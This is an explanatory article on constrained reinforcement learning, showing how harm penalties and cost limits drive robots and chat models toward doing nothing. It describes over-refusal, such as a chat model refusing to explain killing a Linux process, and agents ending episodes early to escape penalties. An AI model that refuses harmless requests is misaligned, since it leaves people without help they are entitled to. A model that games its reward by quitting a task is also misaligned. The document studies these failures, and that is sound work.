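# When safety penalties make inaction optimal in reinforcement learning, robotics and refusal training

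## Rewards, costs and the option of doing nothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers who want such a system to do a task without breaking things or hurting people usually add a second score that counts the harm, and either subtract it from the reward or require it to stay below a limit. A system can keep its harm score low by doing the task carefully or by not doing it at all, and training has produced inaction in machines that otherwise have little in common.

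*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained a simulated robot car to drive to a goal on a floor scattered with hazards and vases, with the permitted amount of harm set to zero. Cars trained with two established algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and its relative C-TRPO, stayed away from the area where the objects lay. Their average task scores were −0.89 and −2.1. A robot in this task gains reward by moving closer to the goal and loses it by moving away (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, 2026), so a car that never moved would have done better, scoring about zero. The trained cars did not reach zero harm either, although they came closer to it than cars trained with other algorithms.

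In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) rewarded a robot hand for pressing a block and penalised it for sudden increases in force, and the hand learned not to touch anything.

Chat models have a similar problem when they refuse harmless requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints an early model's reply to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. The model declined to give advice on harming Linux processes "or any other living being". Such refusals have since become less common.

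This kind of behaviour, which is useless for the task but causes almost no measured harm, is a *null policy*. It may be the best policy under the scores the designers chose. It may also be a *learning trap*, where a better policy exists under the same scores but training has settled on a worse one. In the Linux refusal, the model seems instead to have treated a harmless request as dangerous. All of these look like inaction from outside, so we need separate terms to tell them apart.

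### Learning from reward

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the subject as learning "how to map situations to actions" to maximise a numerical reward. The situation is the *state*. For the robot car, it consists of the car's own motion and its distance sensor readings. The *action* is what the system does next, here a command to the two driven wheels. The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Until the episode ends, the environment supplies a new state and a reward after every action. The total reward over an episode is the *return*.

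Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1, and maximise the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Wagner and colleagues used γ = 0.99, a common choice. At that setting a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps counts for only 0.37, while a penalty of 0.5 after ten steps counts for 0.45. A trip with one early knock and a late success is then worth less than no trip, though the undiscounted sum is positive. (Researchers mostly publish plain totals per episode, so the numbers in their results need not be the numbers that training maximised.)

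The learner has to find out which actions are right by trying them, and the reward may come long after the actions that earned it. Designers can make this easier with *dense* rewards, such as the small reward at each step for getting nearer to the goal. The robot hand had a *sparse* reward of a single point for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons of force. Until it happened to press hard enough, contact brought only the penalty. If the hand stopped touching things, it would get no more evidence about what touching would bring.

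### A price on harm, or a limit

The second score is the *cost*, a count of unwanted events such as collisions. The designer can penalize cost by picking a weight λ and training the system on reward minus λ times cost. Another option is to constrain cost by setting a *cost limit* d and seeking the highest return among policies whose average cost is at most d.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of an early set of test environments, illustrates the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

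The formal name for the constrained version is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return of policy π and J_C its expected cost, both usually discounted. A common way to solve it is to maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) while adjusting λ during training. In this role λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant and has no influence on which policy wins, so what remains is the penalty problem. In theory the right λ gives the same solution as the constraint.

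A made-up warehouse robot shows how the two devices come apart. Suppose it has only three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Wins under a penalty if | Wins under a limit if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive fast | 10 | 4 | λ is below 1.33 | d is 4 or more |
| Drive carefully | 6 | 1 | λ is between 1.33 and 6 | d is at least 1 but below 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | λ is above 6 | d is below 1 |

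Either a penalty or a limit can make standing still the robot's best option. If the reward for each delivery is multiplied by a hundred, every threshold for the penalty λ also rises a hundredfold, but the thresholds for the limit d don't change. A large enough reward will therefore always get the robot moving under a penalty, while under a limit of 0.5 it stands still however valuable the deliveries are.

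The three policies in the table also form a *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other policy has both higher return and lower cost than any of them. How much a cost limit reduces return depends on the frontier's shape. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 10 in a simulated goal-reaching task, the average return under one standard method fell from 22.8 to 6.6. In a task of driving in circles, the same change barely affected the return, which went from 41.8 to 42.4. The value of d alone is therefore a poor measure of how strict a safety requirement is.

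J_C is also an average, so a limit of 25 admits a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of four and none in the rest. Wagner and colleagues accept this for battery use or wear and tear, but not for a robot that might hit a person. For such cases they require the probability of any cost to be zero, so they set the permitted harm in their experiments to zero. This is the strictest possible limit, and it rules out the most alternatives to a null policy.

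### Why the null policy is nearly always on offer

For a robot car, the null policy is to stand still, drive somewhere empty or, where the rules allow it, end the episode early. For the hand it is to avoid contact, and for a chat model it is to refuse. Costs in these problems are zero or positive, so a policy with zero cost satisfies every possible limit d, and no penalty weight λ can lower its score. Raising λ lowers the score of any policy that does some work at some risk, and lowering d can put that policy over the limit.

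Inaction can be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway or a two-legged robot stops balancing. In the benchmarks, though, an agent that stays still usually incurs no penalty.

Doing nothing is also easy to learn, because standing still takes the same action in every state, whereas reaching a goal between obstacles takes a long chain of actions, each suited to the current state. Similarly, a refusal need not depend on the question. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly all outright refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4 consisted of the same stock sentence of apology.

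Doing nothing and being skilfully cautious can produce the same cost. In one of Wagner and colleagues' tasks, a one-legged hopping robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. C-TRPO ended with a cost of practically zero and a return of 4.2, while CPO ended with a cost of zero and a return of 880. Only the return shows that the C-TRPO robot was hardly hopping.

Even the return captures only part of the effect of inaction. The navigation tasks in this family of benchmarks penalize touching hazards, displacing them and leaving a safe area, but a goal that the robot never reaches appears only as missing reward. Neither the rewards nor the costs include harm to third parties. If OpenAI's imaginary car stopped across a junction and held up an ambulance, it would lose a fare but pay no fine. Similarly, a parent who asks a chat model how much fever medicine to give a small child, and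 gets a refusal, has received no harmful text. The parent may then guess the dose, and no cost function in common use would register that.

Developers know about this gap. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic denies that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and treats the risk of too much caution as seriously as the risk of harm. Measuring the effect of that caution is harder. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, passed some refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods are defensible, but they penalize the same refusals by different amounts.

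### How people's preferences become a reward

For a chat model, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply and the policy is the model. There is no obvious reward, because no sensor can measure whether an answer was good. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) therefore derives the reward from human judgement. Lambert divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between alternative replies and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

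The usual reward model gives each reply a number r and takes the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of 2 points, for instance, means that about 88 people in 100 would choose A. Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so the null policy has no fixed reward. A motionless robot earns zero because the designer wrote the reward that way, whereas a refusal's score depends on the comparisons. If the people who supplied them mostly preferred a polite refusal to a frank answer on anything that sounded dangerous, refusing earns a high reward, and the model learns to do it as readily as it would learn good grammar.

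Reward models are imperfect, and a language model that chases their scores too hard drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a further term, β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the current model and the model at the start of this stage. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. This too is a penalty, but on change, not on harm. The policy that maximises the combined score has a known form, which Lambert derives:

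π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Here x is the prompt, y a reply and π_ref the starting model. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the starting model refuses a question once in 100 tries, and the reward model scores all refusals 5 points above all answers. With β = 1, the ideal result of training is a model that refuses about 60 times in 100. With β = 2, it refuses about 11 times. A strong KL term therefore limits how far training can increase refusals, but it also preserves refusals that the starting model already had.

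Lambert warns against blaming RLHF itself for refusals like the Linux one. The developers' guidelines for their training data set the balance between safety and other aims, and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation, also contributed. Some refusals come instead from separate classifiers, which many services run to screen requests and replies. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin on cybersecurity and acknowledged that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

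### Two error rates

A chat model can make two kinds of refusal error. *Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request, or in the words of Anthropic's 2026 report on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, "refusing to respond to benign prompts". *Harmful compliance* is producing harmful content in response to a harmful request. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content, so measuring both requires two sets of prompts.

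XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They wrote the unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on over-refusal and 0% on harmful compliance, and a model that answers everything scores the reverse. Testing with only one of the two sets would make one of these models look flawless. Some replies refuse in the opening sentence and then answer anyway, and Röttger and colleagues count those separately as partial refusals.

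The rates at which a model refuses harmful and harmless requests can rise together, but they do not have to. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones, as one would expect if the model had simply become more cautious. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A model can do both only by getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

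## When doing nothing is the best policy

Suppose the warehouse robot now has fewer accidents. Driving fast still earns a return of 10 but causes only 0.5 collisions per episode on average, and driving carefully still earns 6 but causes only 0.1. Standing still earns nothing and causes no collisions. With a penalty of λ per collision, the three policies score 10 − 0.5λ, 6 − 0.1λ and 0. Driving fast is best when λ is below 10, driving carefully is best between 10 and 60, and standing still is best above 60.

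When λ is above 60, a robot that does nothing is correctly optimizing its objective. Careful driving earns 60 points for every collision it causes, so if the designer sets λ to 70, the collision penalty outweighs anything the robot can earn by driving. A better learning algorithm would only learn to do nothing sooner, so a designer who didn't intend this needs a lower λ or a safer way of driving.

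### The same robot under a cost limit

Under a cost limit d, the robot may do better by mixing policies, choosing one at random at the start of each episode. When d = 0.3, driving fast exceeds the limit, while driving carefully incurs only a third of the allowed cost. Doing each in half of the episodes gives an average cost of exactly 0.3 and an average reward of 8. When d = 0.05, even careful driving exceeds the limit, and the robot does best by driving carefully in half of its episodes and standing still in the rest.

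| Cost limit d | Best policy | Return | Matching λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | Half fast, half careful | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | Always careful | 6 | 10 to 60 |
| 0.05 | Half careful, half standing still | 3 | 60 |
| 0 | Always standing still | 0 | 60 or more |

The matching λ is the slope of the Pareto frontier at the limit d. Between careful and fast driving, return rises by 4 while cost rises by 0.4, so the slope is 10. Between standing still and careful driving the slope is 60, so at d = 0.05 an extra 0.01 of permitted cost would raise return by 0.6. At d = 0.1 the frontier has a corner, and any λ between 10 and 60 matches the limit. Spoor and colleagues use this slope to describe how restrictive a limit is.

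Even the right λ does not determine what the robot does. At λ = 60, careful driving, standing still and every mixture of the two all score zero. A learner that maximises the penalised score may therefore end up always standing still, which loses 3 points of return, or always driving carefully, which causes twice the permitted collisions. A 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this happens in general. The best policy under a limit may need randomness, but a problem with a single score always has a best policy without any, so combining the two scores with the right λ can't be enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one safe and one unsafe action, in which the best policy under the limit takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. The matching penalty makes the two actions equally good, so a policy that always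 fails is as optimal as one that never does. Algorithms that adjust λ during training must handle such ties.

Randomising may also be unacceptable because, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out, it is hard to hold anyone to account for a coin toss. But if the warehouse robot must commit to one policy, standing still is its only option at every limit below 0.1, and it forgoes the 3 points it could have earned by randomising at d = 0.05.

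The best amount of inaction can depend on where episodes begin. In the post's example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there and score nothing, or move right and gain a point of reward while losing a point on a safety score that must average at least zero. Episodes that start on the right earn a point on both. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the agent should stay put in two thirds of those. If all of them do, it should never move, because the safety points lost by moving can only be offset by episodes that start on the right.

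### The general condition

Let m be the policy with the highest return among those with the lowest achievable cost. A more harmful policy π beats m only if its extra return exceeds λ times its extra cost, or in other words if

λ < (R_π − R_m) / (C_π − C_m),

where R and C are the average return and cost of each policy. With a finite number of policies, the right-hand side has a largest value, and m is the best policy for any λ above it. For the warehouse robot, m is standing still. The ratio is 20 for fast driving and 60 for careful driving, which gives the threshold of 60.

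A large enough penalty therefore selects the highest-return policy among the least harmful ones. That policy is inaction only if no useful policy is equally harmless. Suppose the robot can also wait until the aisle is empty and then deliver, for a return of 2 and no collisions. Waiting now beats standing still at every λ, because neither incurs a penalty and waiting has the higher return. The robot switches from careful driving to waiting at λ = 40, and raising λ further does not change its choice. At d = 0, its return is 2 instead of 0.

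If a robot can vary its speed continuously, there may be no penalty weight λ above which stopping is optimal. Suppose the robot can get a return of 10√c by accepting a cost of c. The penalised score 10√c − λc is highest at c = 25/λ², where the return is 50/λ. That return is 5 at λ = 10 and 0.5 at λ = 100. The robot never stops completely, but at λ = 1,000 it does almost no useful work.

For inaction to be optimal, it must also be among the least harmful policies. If the cost function counts the danger of stopping on a motorway, a large penalty weight λ favours the policy that gets the car off the road at the lowest risk.

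### How large a penalty has to be

A designer who wants a machine never to fail must set the penalty for failure above a threshold. Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite threshold exists if the environment responds to actions without randomness, the machine starts where it can still avoid failure, and failure, once unavoidable, arrives within a fixed number of steps T. With any penalty above the threshold, every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem is also optimal among policies that never fail.

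Their formula for the threshold contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps between the fatal move and the failure, so a long delay can make the threshold very large. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, the penalty is discounted to about half a percent of its size, so it has to be nearly 200 times as large as one that takes effect at once.

One example in the paper is a robot on a shelf. The robot loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and a badly designed reward gives it points while it falls off the edge. With the settings used in the paper's plots, a penalty above about 4.4 for hitting the floor keeps the robot on the shelf if the fall lasts one unit of time. If the fall lasts three units, the formula gives a threshold of about 39. Above the threshold, the robot drives to the far end instead of freezing, because the far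 end is safe and stops the losses.

The task reward also affects the threshold. For a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the satellite was rewarded only for reaching a stable orbit. When it was rewarded for being at roughly the right distance, regardless of speed, the threshold rose to 111. When high speeds and thruster use earned negative rewards, the threshold was 136.

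Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow randomness. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, which is the least-cost condition again. Their result applies to undiscounted tasks in which unsafe states end the episode. The reward for entering one must be below

(R_min − R_max) · D / C,

or below R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any starting point. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. D times the range of rewards is the most that a policy could gain by taking risks, and C is the least extra risk it could take, so at this price no risk pays.

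The paper's example is a chain of four states in which each step carries a penalty of 1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy is to enter it immediately, because that takes fewer steps. In the version without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, and any penalty above 2 for entering the unsafe state makes going to the goal the best policy.

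The formula gives the smallest sufficient penalty in the chain, but in other tasks a designer who follows it may set a larger penalty than needed. For example, a robot that earns 1 at a safe exit and 0 at an unsafe one, each a single step away, chooses the safe exit without any penalty, yet the formula gives a penalty of 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the formula as the smallest sufficient penalty, but it is better read as a worst-case bound.

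Neither theorem guarantees that the optimal policy does useful work. If standing still is the only way never to fail, it is the optimal policy under any penalty above the threshold of Massiani and colleagues. The *ROSARL* theorem rules out standing still by assuming that a policy that never finishes has an infinitely bad score, but many benchmarks don't score policies this way.

Both thresholds also depend on quantities that designers seldom know, such as the time to failure or the value of the best safe policy. Spoor and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that finding the best λ can be as hard as solving the learning problem. This difficulty makes it tempting to simply pick a very large value.

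### Why too large a penalty harms training

If the warehouse robot can wait for an empty aisle, the same policy is optimal for every λ above 40. But the robot has to learn this skill first. Suppose that its early attempts each earn 0.5 and cause 0.2 collisions on average. At λ = 50, such an attempt scores −9.5, standing still scores 0, and the finished skill would score 2. A learner that moves towards whatever scores better at the moment will settle on standing still. At λ = 2, the same attempt scores 0.1, so practising is worthwhile, but the best policy in the end is driving fast. No fixed λ makes early attempts score better than standing still and also makes the safe policy optimal, which is a reason to raise the penalty gradually.

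Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, warn that too large a penalty can keep an agent from exploring enough, while too small a penalty can have hazardous consequences. Massiani and colleagues also mention numerical problems. A network that has to predict penalties in the tens of thousands may not capture a difference of 2 between waiting and standing still. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory any larger one is just as good.

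Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a patch of lava. With small penalties the agent ended in the lava, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy. This is evidence that excessive penalties slow learning, but not that they stop it permanently. The agent kept a separate value for every action in every square and took a random action 10% of the time, so it kept gathering information.

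Neural networks are a harder case because the same weights produce the values of both safe and unsafe states. A penalty on unsafe states can therefore lower the values of safe ones, and the proof in *Safe Value Functions* no longer applies. The paper leaves open whether any finite penalty is enough for neural network policies.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, covers algorithms that add a bonus for acting unpredictably, a common way to encourage exploration. The resulting policies give every action some probability, including the dangerous ones, so no finite penalty can rule out failure altogether. The researchers proved that a finite penalty is still enough to make the most likely action in every state safe. They then trained a simulated one-legged robot with a penalty of 500 for states that count as falling.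 As they raised the bonus, the robot learned either to hop forward more slowly than before or to stand still and collect the reward the task gives for staying upright.

### Ending the episode early

Adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. It can when the system is able to end the episode, because the reward after the end usually counts as zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Ending the episode is the worst possible outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if they lie between −1 and 0, in which case the agent will take any action that is certain to end it.

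If an agent can quit without penalty, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is not worth pursuing when each step carries a penalty above 0.1. A penalty of 1 for quitting raises that threshold to 0.2. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describe a classic grid world with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, where moves sometimes go sideways. When the penalty per step is 0.04, the robot takes a long route to avoid the bad exit. Between 0.085 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route and accepts some risk of ending up in the bad exit. Above 1.63, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. When steps bring a positive reward, it never leaves.

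A penalty on every step, which designers often add to discourage dawdling, can lead the system to end the task early. Penalties for harm have the same effect if the system predicts that they will continue. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mapped how well different policies balanced a pendulum when the episode stopped as soon as the pendulum tilted too far. With penalties alone, the map had an additional peak where the policy tipped the pendulum over to stop the penalties. Adding a penalty for ending early, or a reward for every step survived, reduced the problem. Training for a household-robot task has also led to episodes ending early.

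The bonus can also reward doing nothing, as it did for the one-legged robot that stood still and the grid-world robot that never left. Tests therefore need to check for a bias towards prolonging an episode as well as a bias towards ending it early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of three-state tasks, one with a reward of +1 at every step and the other with −1. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the second and badly on the first, so a designer who ran only the second could mistake the bias for skill.

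Language models can stop early as well. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model penalised for every step of its reasoning might cut its answer short and leave the problem unsolved. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a model that makes an image, then checks and repairs it over several rounds until it declares the work done. At first, a false declaration carried a penalty of 0.5 and a correct one earned no bonus, so declaring carried an expected penalty unless the image was certain to be right. The researchers then added a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing images that were already right, which lowered the confidence at which stopping broke even from 100% to 50%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79%, and 112 of the model's 116 failures were faulty images it had declared finished.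 Each setting had only one training run, so the drop in accuracy could partly be chance.

### Three causes of inaction

Inaction is a *true optimum* when no available policy scores better under the designer's reward and penalty. The warehouse robot with its original three policies and λ = 70 is an example. More training won't help, because the robot will move only if the scores change or if it can do something new.

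The robot that stopped practising at λ = 50 is in a *learning trap*, because waiting for an empty aisle would have scored better.

The third cause is *overestimated risk*. Suppose λ is 30, so careful driving is the best policy, with a score of 3. If the robot estimates the collision rate at 0.3 instead of the true 0.1, careful driving seems to score −3 and the robot stands still, which would be the best policy if the estimate were correct.

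These causes can overlap. A robot that overestimates the risk of driving stops driving and then collects no evidence that would correct the estimate, so the error persists. It also matters whose estimate is wrong. When human raters mark down harmless advice, refusing may maximize the reward they have created, even though they overestimated the actual risk.

Theory can sometimes show that a cautious policy was not optimal. The hopping robot trained with CPO received far more reward than the one trained with C-TRPO at practically the same safety cost, so the C-TRPO robot's near-inaction was not optimal. The robot cars that kept away from the hazards would probably have scored lower than a motionless car. Neither comparison shows whether the robots had misjudged the risk or had failed to find a better way to move.

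Ruling out the other two causes is much harder. Finding one useful policy with the same low cost proves that inaction wasn't optimal, but failing to find one proves little, because the search may have ended in the same trap. The formulas don't settle the question either, because they require the return and cost of policies that nobody has trained. A chat model may have no λ to compare with a threshold, because the people who compared its answers weighed helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. Any of the three causes could produce a refusal, so telling them apart requires experiments on the system itself.

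## How Lagrangian methods set the penalty, and how they overshoot

A designer who knows how many collisions are tolerable seldom knows which penalty weight λ will keep the system at that limit. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training, raising it while the system exceeds the limit and lowering it while the system stays below. λ can overshoot the right value, and a robot that trains under too high a λ may stop doing its task, sometimes permanently.

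### Raising and lowering the penalty

The method takes its name from the *Lagrangian*, which is the penalised score from the first section:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Training alternates between two moves. The algorithm first holds λ fixed and changes the policy to increase L. It then measures the policy's average cost and updates the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)),

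where the learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment.

The warehouse robot from earlier can drive fast (return 10, cost 0.5), drive carefully (return 6, cost 0.1) or stand still. Driving fast is best when λ is below 10, and standing still is best when λ is above 60. Suppose the limit d is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the robot always picks the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | λ with η = 10 | Policy | λ with η = 250 | Policy |
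| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0 | Fast |
| 2 | 4 | Fast | 100 | Standing still |
| 3 | 8 | Fast | 75 | Standing still |
| 4 | 12 | Careful | 50 | Careful |
| 5 | 12 | Careful | 50 | Careful |

The cost of fast driving exceeds the limit by 0.4, so with η = 10 each fast round adds 4 to λ. When λ reaches 12, the robot switches to careful driving, whose cost equals the limit, so λ stops changing. With η = 250, the first adjustment raises λ to 100, and the robot stands still. Its cost is then 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 25 per round, and the robot drives again after two rounds of inaction.

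The larger η leads to fewer expected collisions over the first four rounds, 0.6 instead of 1.6. If collisions during training do real damage, that reduction may justify two idle rounds. Any η between 25 and 150 would have taken the robot from fast to careful driving in one step, but a designer can only work out that range after finding the thresholds of 10 and 60. The thresholds also grow in proportion to the reward, so if each delivery earned a hundred times as much, the robot would drive fast for 250 rounds at η = 10 before λ reached the lower threshold.

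The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for the OmniSafe software library gives the same rule and the same warning. A large starting λ or a large η may leave the agent with little reward, and small values may leave its cost over the limit. Solving for λ directly instead of searching gradually doesn't help. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the λ that minimises it is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if the cost is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this jump occurs even when the cost estimate is exact, and proposes a modified objective that makes λ move smoothly.

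### When the limit is zero

With d = 0, the cost can never fall below the limit, so the rule can raise λ but never lower it. At η = 10, each round of fast driving adds 5 to λ and each round of careful driving adds 1. After about fifty rounds of careful driving, λ passes 60, the robot stops, and λ stays there for the rest of training.

For a robot with only these three policies, this is the correct answer. The permanence matters if the robot could still learn to wait for an empty aisle, because its early attempts at that skill beat standing still only when λ is below 2.5, and under a zero limit λ never falls back below 2.5.

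Under a zero limit, chance events also push λ only upward. An unlucky round with collisions raises it, but a lucky round without them leaves it unchanged. Under a positive limit, the lucky round would lower λ, so the errors would partly cancel. Wagner and colleagues therefore consider Lagrangian methods highly sensitive to the starting λ when the limit is zero. Starting too low allows unsafe behaviour, and starting too high can make the policy permanently overcautious. Many implementations cap λ, often at 100, which would be too high to keep the warehouse robot moving but could be too low to stop collisions in a task with larger rewards.

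### What the duality theorem promises

The update rule has a mathematical justification. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A policy within the limit has J_C − d at or below zero, so the penalty term cannot lower its score. D(λ) is therefore at least the best return possible within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between that minimum and the best return within the limit.

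For the warehouse robot at d = 0.1, D(λ) is the largest of 10 − 0.4λ, 6 and 0.1λ. It starts at 10, falls to 6, stays there from λ = 10 to λ = 60 and then rises again. The best return within the limit is also 6, so there is no gap between it and the minimum of D. The slope of D at any λ equals d minus the cost of the policy that is best for that λ, so the update rule always moves λ downhill on D. Because D is convex, the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

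*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained problems of this type, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside the limit. The proof relies on the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose return and cost lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs, which makes the frontier concave. At d = 0.05, for example, the warehouse robot's gap is zero if it can randomise between its policies, but 3 if it must commit to one.

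The theorem concerns the best value, but a training run may never produce a policy that attains it. With d = 0.3 and η = 10, λ climbs to 10 and then alternates between 10 and 12 if the robot breaks the tie at 10 by driving fast. The robot then drives fast in one round and carefully in the next. Over many rounds it averages a return of 8 and a cost of 0.3, as the theory predicts, but the policy left when training stops either exceeds the limit or gets a lower return than it could.

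*Slater's condition* requires that some policy stay strictly inside the limit, so it fails whenever d = 0 and costs cannot be negative. The gap may still be zero, but there may be no finite λ that closes it. For the robot with continuously variable speed, which earned 10√c at a cost of c, D(λ) = 25/λ when the limit is zero. This falls towards 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the update rule raises λ forever while the robot slows down.

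Neural networks weaken the result further. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss from using a network that can only approximate the ideal policy. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the bound is (1 + λ*)·ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the approximation error and λ* is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter problem. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and λ* = 60, the bound allows a loss of 61 when the return can't exceed 100. The guarantee is weakest for strict limits, which tend to need a large λ*. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that the usual networks can't approximate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

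Their proof that the alternating updates converge also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a close-to-optimal policy for every λ. They tested this on a grid world where the short route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when a shortest-path algorithm found the best route for each λ. It shrank more slowly when the agent took a single learning step per round, though the agent still ended up using the safe bridge. Agents that could perceive the grid only very coarsely never learned a successful policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) adds that the gap can reappear when the policy has to perform well under uncertainty about how the environment behaves.

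### Why a real learner may not recover

The warehouse robot returned to careful driving at λ = 50 because it chose from a list of policies with known scores. A neural network has no such list, and many of these algorithms train it only on experience that the current policy has just gathered, so a robot that stands still learns nothing more about driving. Meanwhile, training keeps changing the network's weights, which may erase any driving skill it had learned.

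Suppose the robot has lost that skill by the time λ has fallen to 50. It would have to start again with clumsy attempts, which score far below zero at that λ, so it stays still. Under the positive limit, λ keeps falling to 25 and then to 0, whereas under a zero limit it would have stayed at 100. At λ = 0, driving again scores better than staying still, but fast driving scores highest, so the robot may relearn the wrong skill and repeat the cycle.

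A high λ also leaves the task reward with little influence on learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the learning signal by 1 + λ to keep learning steps at a steady size. At λ = 100, the task reward then has a weight of about 1%, and a network trained on noisy data may not learn from it.

The experimental evidence for failed recovery is indirect. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) started λ at 1,000 for a simple simulated robot. The robot stayed within the cost limit, but its return could be substantially lower, even though the update rule could reduce λ. They also trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, its safety cost was enormous, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward, so the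 useful range of weights can be narrow. But earning nothing may have been the best policy at a weight of 5, so the result doesn't show whether the robot was stuck in a learning trap.

According to Achiam and colleagues, lowering λ slowly from a high starting value can also fail because the right λ depends on what the robot can do. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training. Its cost then rose sharply, faster than λ could adjust.

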